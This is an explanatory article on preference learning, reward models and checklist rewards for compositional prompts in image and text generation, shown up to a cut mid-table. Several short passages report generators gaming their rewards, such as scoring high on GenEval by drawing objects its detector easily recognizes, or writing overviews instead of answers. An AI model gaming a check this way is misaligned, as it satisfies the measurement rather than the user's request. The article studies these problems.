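# Can whole-output human preferences teach models to satisfy specifications with several parts?

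## Preference comparisons, reward models and requests with several parts

Preference learning trains generative models on human choices. People compare two outputs for the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each output a numerical score, and developers use the scores to train the generator. The method is used for chatbots and for text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. It is convenient because nobody has to write down what makes an output good. Someone who couldn't define a well-composed photograph can usually still say which of two photographs is better.

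Some requests do come with a definition of success, though. "Three red cups to the left of a blue plate" specifies two kinds of object, two colours, a number and a position, and a picture with only two cups fails, however good it looks. A request like this, with several parts that must all be satisfied, is a compositional specification. Researchers disagree about whether choices between whole outputs can teach a generator to satisfy one.

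### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user types the cup prompt, the generator returns two pictures, and the user clicks on one. Picture A shows two red cups to the left of a blue plate in warm window light. Picture B shows all three cups in the right place, but the lighting is flat and one handle looks warped.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected clicks of this kind through a web app. A user wrote a prompt, received two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. Their experiments used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. Each example contains the prompt, the two images and the choice, but not the reason for it. A click on picture A might mean that the user loved the light, miscounted the cups, or saw that one was missing and did not mind.

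Even paid annotators work under loose instructions. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs that came with choices already made by users of the image service Midjourney. The annotators weighed aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. The researchers deliberately set no fixed standard, so each annotator decided how to weigh good lighting, for example, against a missing cup.

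A single verdict on a whole output is a holistic signal. The alternative, a decomposed signal, consists of separate judgments on the parts of the request (are there three cups? are they red?) and a stated rule for combining them.

The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their data, starts from CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs a large inner product. HPSv3 starts from a vision-language model, which reads images and text together. Most reward models connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model:

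P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives picture A a score of 2.0 and picture B a score of 1.0, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores toward each other almost three times as strongly. Ma and colleagues instead treat each score as a bell curve with its own width, to allow for raters who disagree.

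Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same 0.73 probability, because only the difference counts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the generator that best satisfies the training objective. So no particular score means that an image satisfies the request. A score of 2.0 means only that the image should be preferred to one that scores 1.0 under the same prompt.

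These models predict people's choices fairly well. PickScore matched users' choices on unseen prompts 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half a point for some ties. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a more attractive image than plain CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness, meaning how fully an output satisfies what the prompt states. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the image pairs being compared. Two images made from the same prompt tend to differ in style, visual flaws and correctness all at once, so a reward model can predict many choices from looks alone.

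### From a score to a better output

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator draws n images for the prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, raters preferred images selected by PickScore to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Selection can return a correct image only if at least one of the n images is correct. If a generator gets the cup prompt right once in ten attempts, sixteen attempts will include at least one correct image about 81% of the time, and the user will see a correct image only if the reward model ranks it above every wrong one.

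Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The usual objective, for pictures and text alike, is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained generator, original generator)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained generator's outputs have moved from those of the original, and β sets the price of moving. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, apply a version of this to image generators. For each prompt the generator produces a group of images. The algorithm scores them all, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. With four cup pictures scoring 1, 2, 2 and 3, the results are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update then makes the steps that led to the last picture more probable and those that led to the first less so. This, too, is a relative measure: if the best picture of the four has only two cups,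 training still reinforces it. The KL term earns its place, since training on PickScore without it left image quality intact but made the pictures for a given prompt look alike.

Liu and colleagues used the same algorithm with a decomposed reward. Reinforcement learning works the same way wherever the reward comes from. When a request specifies a count, a program compares the number of objects it detects with the number requested. The reward falls in proportion to the error, so producing two cups instead of three gives a reward of 0.67.

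Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization trains the generator directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry loss with the generator's probabilities, measured against those of a frozen reference copy.

### Atoms, binding and near misses

Measuring how close an output comes to a specification requires a unit. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) counts atoms, the separately checkable parts of a prompt. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms (the number, the colour and the animal), and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. By the same count, the cup prompt has six (cups, plate, red, blue, three, and to the left of). *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) represents requests like this as logical conjunctions. There are exactly three cups, *and* they are red, *and* there is a plate, *and* it is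 blue, *and* the cups stand to its left. If any part is false, the whole conjunction is false, however well the output satisfies the other parts.

Including the requested objects and attributes in a picture is easier than assigning each attribute to the right object, which researchers call binding. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair, for which a model may draw yellow curtains and a blue chair. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes such swapping from leakage, where a colour spreads to things in the background. Models can make similar mistakes with relations, such as drawing the right plate and cups but putting the plate on the wrong side of the cups.

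A near miss satisfies every atom except one. For the cup prompt, that might be two red cups instead of three, or a white plate instead of a blue one. Blue cups beside a red plate include something for every word of the prompt, but they are not strictly a near miss because two colour atoms are wrong. Near misses matter more as generators improve. A weak generator can learn a good deal from a signal that distinguishes cups from no cups, but a strong one already draws cups and plates, so it needs a signal that distinguishes three cups from two.

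Requests for text can also have several parts. For example, "Announce our new kettle in exactly three bullet points and at most 80 words, all in lowercase, using the word 'warranty' twice and no commas" states five constraints. An announcement that contains a single comma but meets the other four is a near miss. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test built from constraints like these. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, all of which a short program can check. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. Programs can still misjudge the constraints that it includes. For example, a model told to end an email with a given sentence may put that sentence in bold, and a naive program will then count the formatting marks as an error.

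IFEval measures both atom-level accuracy, the share of individual parts (here, constraints) that are right, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of outputs in which every part is right. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% at the atom level and 76.9% at the prompt level, while Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1%. The gaps between the two measures are modest because each prompt was generated with only one to three constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) also reports both measures for IFEval and for IFBench, a harder test with 58 types of constraint.

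With more parts the gap grows quickly. If a generator gets each part right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all parts hold is 0.9 multiplied by itself once per part:

| Parts in the request | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 6 (the cup prompt) | 53% |
| 10 | 35% |

To satisfy 90% of ten-part requests, a generator must get each part right about 99% of the time.

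The parts may not succeed or fail independently, so joint success can be higher or lower than the product of their separate success rates. With five parts at 90% each, it could be as high as 90%, if all the errors fell in the same pictures, or as low as 50%, if every error fell in a different picture. Vatsa and colleagues argue that image generators usually fall below the product because the parts interfere. For example, enforcing the layout may spoil the count, or the count may be right but the colours wrong. In their illustration, three abilities at 70% each would give 34% together if they were independent, but interference lowers that to about 20%. Whatever the cause, real generators show a wide gap between success on parts and success on whole prompts. On the prompts of Kamath and colleagues, which have three to ten atoms, the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of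 whole prompts.

### GenEval as a test

Many experiments on this subject report a score on GenEval, a test that Ghosh and colleagues published in 2023. A program generated its 553 prompts by filling six templates with common objects, colours, positions and numbers from two to four. The last column gives the results of IF-XL, the strongest open model that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

| Task | Prompts | Example | IF-XL, 2023 |
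|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a cup | 97% |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a cup and a bowl | 74% |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three cups | 66% |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red cup | 81% |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cup left of a bowl | 13% |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a blue bowl | 35% |

The generator makes four images per prompt. An object detector finds and outlines the objects in each one. A program counts them and compares the centres of their outlines to work out which object is to the left of another. For colour, the program cuts out each object, greys out the background and uses CLIP to pick the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. The overall score is the average of the six task scores. IF-XL scored 61%.

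These verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts 83% of the time, close to the 88% at which annotators agreed with each other. The detector did worst on clip art and on overlapping objects of the same kind, and holes in an object, such as the gap in a cup's handle, could mislead the colour check.

No GenEval prompt is as demanding as the cup request. Its longest template has four atoms, and no template combines a count with a colour or a colour with a position. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human annotations on images from eight generators and found that GenEval's automatic checks had become less accurate as generators improved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% by detector and 93.1% by human judgment. When each prompt was reworded in more detail, people passed 96.7% of its images. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for correcting images during generation, therefore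 treats the original GenEval as secondary evidence.

Generators trained on GenEval's own checks score very high on it. Liu and colleagues raised one generator's score from 63% to 95%, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later method at 97%. Pictures that people find almost faultless get lower scores than these from the detector, so part of the gain probably comes from learning to draw objects in a way that the detector easily recognizes.

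### What the question asks

"Can preferences between whole outputs teach a generator to satisfy a specification?" can mean three different things, and they can have different answers.

One version of the question is whether raters' choices contain any information about each part of a request. If users comparing two pictures don't notice that one is missing a cup, or don't let it affect their choice, no statistical method can recover the requested number of cups, three, from the comparisons.

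The problem can be in the reward model. Raters might quite consistently favour images with the correct count, while the model fits most of their choices by lighting and sharpness and then gives a higher score to an image whose count is slightly wrong.

The question can also be whether the generator learns from the score it receives. Even a reward model that ranks three cups above two cannot help a generator that never draws three, because there are no correct outputs to reinforce. A generator may also find an easier way to raise the score than meeting the specification.

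There are three competing positions. The first is that whole-output judgments suffice if there are enough of them and the reward model is capable enough to detect what the raters saw. The second is that a specification must be split into checkable parts, because a single verdict doesn't show which part failed. The third is to combine the two signals, using checks for what the prompt states and preferences for how the result looks or reads. One training run in *Flow-OPD* (2026) does this by alternating rewards, with three rounds of GenEval's checks and one round of checks on rendered text for every round of PickScore.

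## The view that judgments of whole outputs are enough

Defenders of whole-output preferences accept that the cup prompt has parts. They argue that raters respond to those parts when they choose, so a reward model that predicts the choices well enough must respond to them too. If a generator still draws two cups instead of three, the remedy in their view is more comparisons or a better reward model, with no need for a checklist. The strongest experimental support comes from *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which an image generator's accuracy on counting prompts rose from 50% to 80% after it was trained on a preference score.

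### Four arguments

If a prompt asks for three cups, a rater comparing two equally attractive pictures, one with three cups and one with two, will usually choose the one with three. Few real pairs are so evenly matched, but a weak preference for the right count is enough if there are many pairs. Suppose the picture with the right count wins 60% of the time, while everything else about the pictures varies freely. In 100 such pairs, chance moves that figure by about five percentage points, so the preference is barely detectable. In 10,000 pairs, chance moves it by half a point. Even if the count differs in only 1% of pairs, a dataset of a million comparisons contains 10,000 such pairs.

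This works only if the other differences between the pictures are unrelated to the count, which is often not the case. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) presents a dataset of 918,315 pairs, 80% of which compare pictures from different generators. A stronger generator tends to produce both sharper pictures and more accurate counts, so more pairs of the same kind won't separate sharpness from accuracy. *HPSv3++* (2026), which describes a successor to HPSv3, reduces the problem by taking both pictures in each of its new pairs from the same generator.

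A second argument is that a single score can, in principle, represent whether an output satisfies a request with six parts. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require the score to be a sum over parts. A reward model could give 4 to any picture that satisfies the whole cup prompt and 0 to every other picture. The Bradley-Terry formula would then predict that people choose a fully correct picture over a near miss 98% of the time and split evenly between two incorrect pictures. The same score could also include a small bonus for good lighting. A large neural network can approximate a function like this, but training on real choices might instead produce a simpler function that predicts those choices almost as well.

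A reward model starts from a pretrained network, called its backbone. Networks trained on large sets of captioned images already represent objects, colours and positions before any preference training, so the comparisons only have to teach how to rank. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this by training the same reward model with and without pretrained weights. After one pass through the training data, the pretrained version matched 71.9% of human choices on the test set of HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3. The version with random starting weights reached 59.3%, and only 63.0% after three passes. But pretraining alone doesn't teach the ranking. Plain CLIP scores 48.6% on the same test, slightly below chance, while PickScore, which is CLIP after preference training, scores 65.6%. These figures measure agreement with overall preferences, so they don't show how well any of these networks represents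 the number of objects in an image.

Defenders also point to what a request leaves out. The cup prompt doesn't mention that each cup should have one handle or that cups rest on surfaces. A checker with six questions would pass a picture of three half-melted red cups, but a rater would reject it. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) compares several trained versions of one image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M). The rating from an automatic aesthetic predictor fell from 5.36 to 5.32 in the version trained with Flow-GRPO on GenEval's checks, while a version evidently trained on PickScore reached 5.90. Similarly, a written announcement can meet all five constraints on length, format and wording and still describe the kettle badly.

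### More comparisons and larger backbones

In practice, this view has led researchers to collect more and more comparisons. The table gives the sizes of five datasets, as listed by Ma and colleagues. It also gives the share of HPDv3 test choices that each dataset's reward model predicts, as listed by Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Who chose | Reward model | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
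| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 137,000 | annotators | ImageReward | 58.6% |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 584,000 | app users | PickScore | 65.6% |
| HPDv2 (2023) | 798,000 | annotators | HPSv2 | 65.3% |
| MHP (2024) | 918,000 | annotators | MPS | 64.3% |
| HPDv3 (2025) | 1,170,000 | annotators and Midjourney users | HPSv3 | 76.9% |

Accuracy did not improve from PickScore to MPS, although the datasets grew by more than half. It rose sharply with HPSv3, which had more data, a vision-language backbone instead of CLIP, and the advantage of a test set drawn from its own collection. The backbone probably accounts for much of the gain, since a version of HPSv3 with 2 billion parameters instead of 7 billion scores 66.3%, hardly better than PickScore. That fits the argument about pretrained backbones better than the view that more comparisons are enough to raise accuracy. The gain is also weak evidence about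 learning specifications, because HPSv3 predicts overall choices well but still does poorly on some visual tests.

Ma and colleagues also tried to improve the labels. Candidates for annotation had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and average agreement between annotators rose to 76.5%, from 59.9% in HPDv2. For the annotated data, HPSv3 trained only on pairs where confidence in the label exceeded 95%. This filter removes noise, but it may also remove useful evidence. If one picture has the right number of cups and the other has better light, annotators are likely to disagree, and the filter then discards the pair. The remaining pairs will more often be ones where the better-looking picture is also more accurate.

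Annotators for some of the later datasets do more than choose the better picture. For the 2024 dataset with 918,315 pairs, they judged each pair on four dimensions. *HPSv3++* adds 95,000 pairs judged on how well the picture follows the text and 117,000 judged on aesthetics. Its reward model predicts 88.1% of the text-following choices in its own test set, compared with 73.3% for HPSv3. Reinforcement learning with this reward on 15,486 user prompts improved the GenEval scores of three generators. A text-following judgment still covers the whole prompt, so it doesn't show which part failed. But it doesn't ask annotators to consider lighting, so these results support whole-prompt judgments more than they support the single overall choice the field began with.

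For text, the standard precedent is OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). OpenAI trained a reward model on labellers' rankings of complete answers, then used it to train language models by reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT models also followed explicit constraints, such as a length limit, more often than GPT-3 did. However, the training began with example answers that people had written, so these improvements can't be attributed to the rankings alone.

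### What outcome feedback can teach in theory

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this dispute, between outcome supervision, which gives one reward for a finished sequence of steps, and process supervision, which gives a reward for each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained on step labels picked correct solutions to mathematics problems more often than those trained on outcomes, at every amount of data tested. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that such gaps probably come from the algorithms rather than from too little information in the outcomes.

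In their setting, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes H actions in a row. Each action a in a situation s earns a reward r(s, a). The learner sees every situation and action in the recorded sequences, but only the total reward of each sequence. It then looks for a step-by-step reward function whose sums match the recorded totals. For a new policy, the error in the estimated average reward is, up to a constant, at most

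H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M / δ) / N )

Here N is the number of recorded sequences, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance of failure. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

The advance is that C compares single steps rather than whole sequences. For example, a task might have ten choices between left and right, where the recorded policy flips a coin each time and the new policy always goes left. Ten lefts in a row appear in one of every 1,024 recordings on average, so an analysis based on whole sequences includes a factor of 1,024. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, a left at any given step appears in about half the recordings, so C is only 2.

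Totals can reveal errors even when a learner overrates one step and underrates the next by the same amount. Many different endings follow from the same situation, so an error in the first half of a sequence that cancels against one ending will fail to cancel against another and will show up in the total. The bound still has a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, H, and keeping the bound fixed requires N to grow with the cube of H.

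Jia and colleagues extend the result to choices between two whole sequences under the Bradley-Terry model. The bound keeps the same kind of coverage but gains a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. The factor is about 7 when V = 1 and about 12,000 when V = 4, the gap between correct and incorrect pictures in the example above. When raters almost all prefer the same output, their choices give little information about how much better it is.

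The theorem concerns steps in time and applies only in a limited way to parts of a specification. If each of the six atoms in the cup prompt is treated as a step worth one sixth of a point, the total is the share of atoms that are right, and the theorem applies if the data show each atom both satisfied and violated. But a picture with two cups fails outright, so a specification isn't a sum. The mathematics can handle this if each situation includes a record of whether every part has held so far and the whole reward is given at the end, but then the data must contain enough fully correct outputs. If each of the six parts holds in half of the recorded pictures, independently, the value of C for a perfect generator rises from 2 to 64. With ten parts it rises to 1,024. The increase is small for a generator that already satisfies most requests in full.

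The theorem also assumes that the learner observes each situation and action, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. With pictures, a reward model instead receives pixels and has to learn to identify the atoms. When a language model writes text word by word, the problem is that each situation includes everything written so far, so only one sequence leads to it. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage by steps then reduces to coverage by whole sequences, so C goes back to 1,024 in the left-right example.

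The theorem covers only learning from a fixed set of recordings. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between the two kinds of feedback can be exponential when the learner gathers its own data, which is closer to how developers train generators on a reward. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies chains of reasoning in which no step is redundant, a fair analogy for a specification whose parts must all hold. It finds that step labels need about 6.7 times fewer examples than whole-chain labels for 20 steps, and 21.7 times fewer for 100. Whole-output judgments are still useful at these ratios, but they require many more examples.

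### A reward model made from an image generator

Zhang and colleagues built their diffusion-based reward model (DRM) from SD3.5-M, an image generator with 2.5 billion parameters. Like other diffusion models, SD3.5-M makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They cut off its last three layers and attached a small network that outputs a score. An earlier project, *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, had used diffusion models in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted the reward model to have better taste. They argue that vision-language models represent what a picture contains better than how it looks, and that a network able to draw good pictures should be better at judging them.

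The researchers trained DRM on 1.4 million preference pairs from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, with no labels for counts, colours or positions. They added a random amount of noise to both pictures in each pair and trained DRM to score the preferred one higher, so it can score unfinished pictures. It matches 74.0% of human choices on clean pictures from the HPDv3 test set, 73.0% at noise level 500 and 65.1% at level 750, where little of the picture is visible.

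The usual algorithm, Flow-GRPO, gives every step in generating a picture the same credit. Zhang and colleagues' variant, Step-GRPO, samples six continuations of the unfinished picture at each generation step, scores them with DRM and reinforces the better ones. The reward rose about 2.5 times faster per training step than with Flow-GRPO. Step-GRPO gives separate feedback on each generation step, but DRM still scores the whole picture with a single number, so the signal remains holistic.

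| GenEval task | SD3.5-M | After Step-GRPO with DRM |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 99% |
| Two objects | 78% | 93% |
| Counting | 50% | 80% |
| Colours | 81% | 86% |
| Position | 24% | 37% |
| Attribute binding | 52% | 70% |
| Overall | 63% | 78% |

The trained generator overtook SD3.5-L, a larger model from the same family, which scores 71%. If the only new signal was DRM's score, then preferences between whole pictures can teach counting and binding. The generator is still weak at position, and three in ten of its pictures for binding prompts fail, though those prompts have only four atoms.

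Zhang and colleagues never state which prompts they used in the reinforcement learning, and how far the result extends depends partly on those prompts. They say only that their test sets follow Flow-GRPO, a project that has its own GenEval training prompts as well as prompts from users. If Step-GRPO training used short requests such as "a photo of four knives", the pictures being compared differed in little besides correctness. That would still count as learning from preferences, but it would be weaker evidence of what happens with ordinary user prompts.

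How the prompt enters the score is also somewhat unclear. In the formula for training DRM, the score depends only on the noisy picture and the noise level, whereas the formulas for reinforcement learning also include the prompt. The training formula probably omits the prompt as shorthand, since each training example comes with its prompt and SD3.5-M normally processes text and image together. If DRM did not receive the prompt, it could not judge whether four knives were the right number, and the gain in counting would have to come from cleaner, better separated objects that GenEval's detector finds more easily.

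Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built a similar reward model from SD3.5-L, gave it the prompt explicitly and trained it on the same data mixture as HPSv3. They then used each reward to train SD3.5-L with Flow-GRPO on user prompts. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, rated the pictures trained with the new reward higher for realism, detail and visual quality, but those trained with HPSv3 matched the prompt modestly better. Longer training with either reward made the pictures less faithful to the prompt. A diffusion backbone alone is therefore unlikely to explain DRM's gains in counting and binding.

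Zhang and colleagues compare DRM with rival rewards only on preference scores. They trained SD3.5-M on PickScore, HPSv3 and DRM with the same Flow-GRPO recipe. The pictures' HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 9.64 with PickScore, 9.71 with HPSv3 and 10.07 with DRM, and to 10.28 when DRM was used with Step-GRPO. They report a GenEval score only for DRM with Step-GRPO, so these figures don't show whether the GenEval gain came from the reward model, the step-by-step credit or the prompts.

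Two other experiments suggest that the choice of reward does not fully explain the results. In *DiffusionNFT*'s comparison, a version of SD3.5-M, evidently trained on PickScore with ordinary Flow-GRPO, scores 54% on GenEval, nine points below the untrained generator. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) also used PickScore as the reward for SD3.5-M, but trained on GenEval prompts and assigned credit to individual steps. It reports better counting, binding and spatial accuracy than Flow-GRPO. Some of DRM's gain may therefore come from Step-GRPO, and that part would appear with an older reward model too.

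The gain may also shrink with better generators, since SD3.5-M miscounted half the time and had plenty of room to improve. *CAST* (2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong recent generators and found that PickScore's standard deviation was under 5% of its mean, compared with 18–23% for GenEval 2. *CAST* concludes from this narrow spread that preference models are ineffective as training rewards for such generators. The percentages overstate the problem, because the mean of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary and Flow-GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Even a narrow spread can guide training if the more accurate images in a group get higher scores, and *CAST*'s percentages don't measure whether they do.

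## The view that a specification must be split into checkable parts

Researchers who favour decomposition would replace the choice between two cup pictures with questions about each part of the prompt, and compute the reward from the answers. For DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022), raters judged whether a reply broke a particular rule, such as the rule against giving medical advice. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark errors passage by passage and trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. In more recent work on text, language models usually both write and answer the questions. Researchers call the list of questions a checklist or a rubric.

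### What a single verdict leaves out

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for collecting labels item by item because they can be added up to give a preference, but a preference can't be broken back down into labels. Suppose a rater prefers one kettle announcement to another, where the winner's fault is that it contains a comma and the loser's is that it runs to 95 words. The preference records neither fault, while yes/no answers about each constraint would record both. Collecting more comparisons won't separate faults that tend to occur together, such as blur and inaccuracy in pictures, but asking directly about either one will.

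But splitting the judgment into parts doesn't by itself give the generator a signal about which part failed. If the reward is the share of five constraints met, an announcement that fails only on commas and one that fails only on length both get 0.8. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls this reward ambiguity and tries to reduce it with a second model that predicts which words in an answer matter for each constraint. Training then changes the probabilities of those words most, so the penalty for using a comma applies mainly to the comma itself.

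Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 7-billion-parameter language model used in the experiments, met every constraint in 69.7% of IFEval prompts. This rose to 78.6% after training that rewarded the share of constraints met, and to 81.2% with the word-level adjustment added. Training on preference pairs that set a much stronger model's answers against Qwen's own raised the 69.7% baseline only to 71.2%. On *AdvancedIF*, a harder set of expert-written requests (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model went from 29.5% to 30.9% with the constraint-based reward and to 33.7% with the word-level adjustment. Training can therefore benefit from locating failures as well as counting them, at least for text.

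Another argument for splitting is that people disagree less about whether an announcement has three bullet points than about whether it is good. A judge of overall quality can also more easily mistake length or confidence for merit. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more assured. Experts wrote two to ten yes/no questions for each instruction before seeing either answer. Reward models that give a single score picked the better answer 47–50% of the time. Judges that wrote their own questions did so about 58% of the time, and judges given the experts' questions did so about 85% of the time.

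The way the pairs were selected makes single scores look worse than they are on ordinary answers. The gap between 58% and 85% is more informative because it comes from the questions. Models often missed requirements that an instruction implies but doesn't state, such as rest stops on a walking tour for elderly people. That weakness matters less for the cup prompt, which states all six of its parts.

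A program can check some parts of a specification without a judge. For example, language models are unreliable at deciding whether a text uses the word "warranty" exactly twice, but a program of a few lines can count the occurrences. Such checks are less certain for pictures, because a program that counts cups depends on an object detector, which can make mistakes.

A list may also make the judge read the whole request. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) gives an example in which the user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. A language model that rated each answer as a whole gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. When the same model answered checklist questions, it gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0.

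One example proves little, but *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across several tests of judging. A judge averaged 71.3% with a rubric and 64.9% without one. With the rubric, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on precise instructions but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat. A different model wrote the rubrics, so the judge had some outside help.

### From an instruction to a preference pair

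Viswanathan and colleagues built a full training method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, around such lists. The earlier kettle request, with its five constraints on length, format and wording, can illustrate the steps.

The researchers based each checklist on sample answers instead of using the more obvious method, which is to ask a language model to turn the instruction into questions. They first had four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction. They then showed these answers to a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and asked it to list the ways an answer could fail. If one small model writes the wrong number of bullet points and another starts with a capital letter where it shouldn't, both mistakes can become questions. The larger model also gives each question an importance weight from 0 to 100.

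In a manual check of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the lists based on failures 56% of the time and the direct lists 38% of the time. The clearest difference was that questions based on failures more often tested only one thing. On a set of 500 instructions, GPT-4o also chose the lists based on failures more often, by 51% to 41%, although it rated them less complete.

Every checklist also includes the same extra question, with a weight of 100, about whether the answer addresses the request without off-topic material and suits the context. The researchers added it because early models had sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

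Next, the model in training writes two answers. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each answer on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average becomes the judge's score. If a program can check the question exactly, the method averages the judge's score with the program's result, which is 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose answer A contains one comma and otherwise does what the user asked. Answer B has no commas, but it is 95 words long and uses "warranty" only once. With invented weights and judge's scores, the calculation looks like this:

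| Question | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points? | 90 | (96 + 100) / 2 = 98 | (94 + 100) / 2 = 97 |
| At most 80 words? | 80 | (84 + 100) / 2 = 92 | (76 + 0) / 2 = 38 |
| All in lowercase? | 80 | (98 + 100) / 2 = 99 | (98 + 100) / 2 = 99 |
| "Warranty" exactly twice? | 70 | (90 + 100) / 2 = 95 | (60 + 0) / 2 = 30 |
| No commas? | 80 | (70 + 0) / 2 = 35 | (94 + 100) / 2 = 97 |
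| Announces the new kettle? | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| On topic and in a suitable tone? | 100 | 88 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 85.6 | 79.6 |

The method keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on some single question. Here the totals are 6 points apart, but the answers differ by 65 points on "warranty", so the method would probably keep this pair. Answer A becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one. Direct preference optimization then makes A more probable relative to B.

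That last step discards the seven scores. The model is trained only on which whole answer won, as in ordinary preference learning. Answer A won despite its comma, so training now favours it over an answer that has none. The experiment therefore tests whether a checklist chooses better winners than a reward model does, not whether a generator needs feedback on which part failed. If the training works, it also gives some support to the rival view, because it means comparisons between whole answers can teach compliance when the winners are chosen reliably.

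The rule for keeping pairs seems to matter little. Results hardly changed when the researchers selected pairs by the difference in their totals instead, as long as they discarded no more than 40% of the data. Discarding 90% made results worse under either rule.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then repeated the training but used two existing reward models that predict overall preferences, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), to choose the winning responses.

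| What chose the preferred answers | FollowBench: all constraints met | IFEval, strict: all constraints met | InFoBench: single requirements met | AlpacaEval: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 33.5% |
| Skywork | 69.5% | 68.0% | 82.0% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM | 70.4% | 70.2% | 83.5% | 37.6% |
| Checklists | 75.3% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 36.2% |

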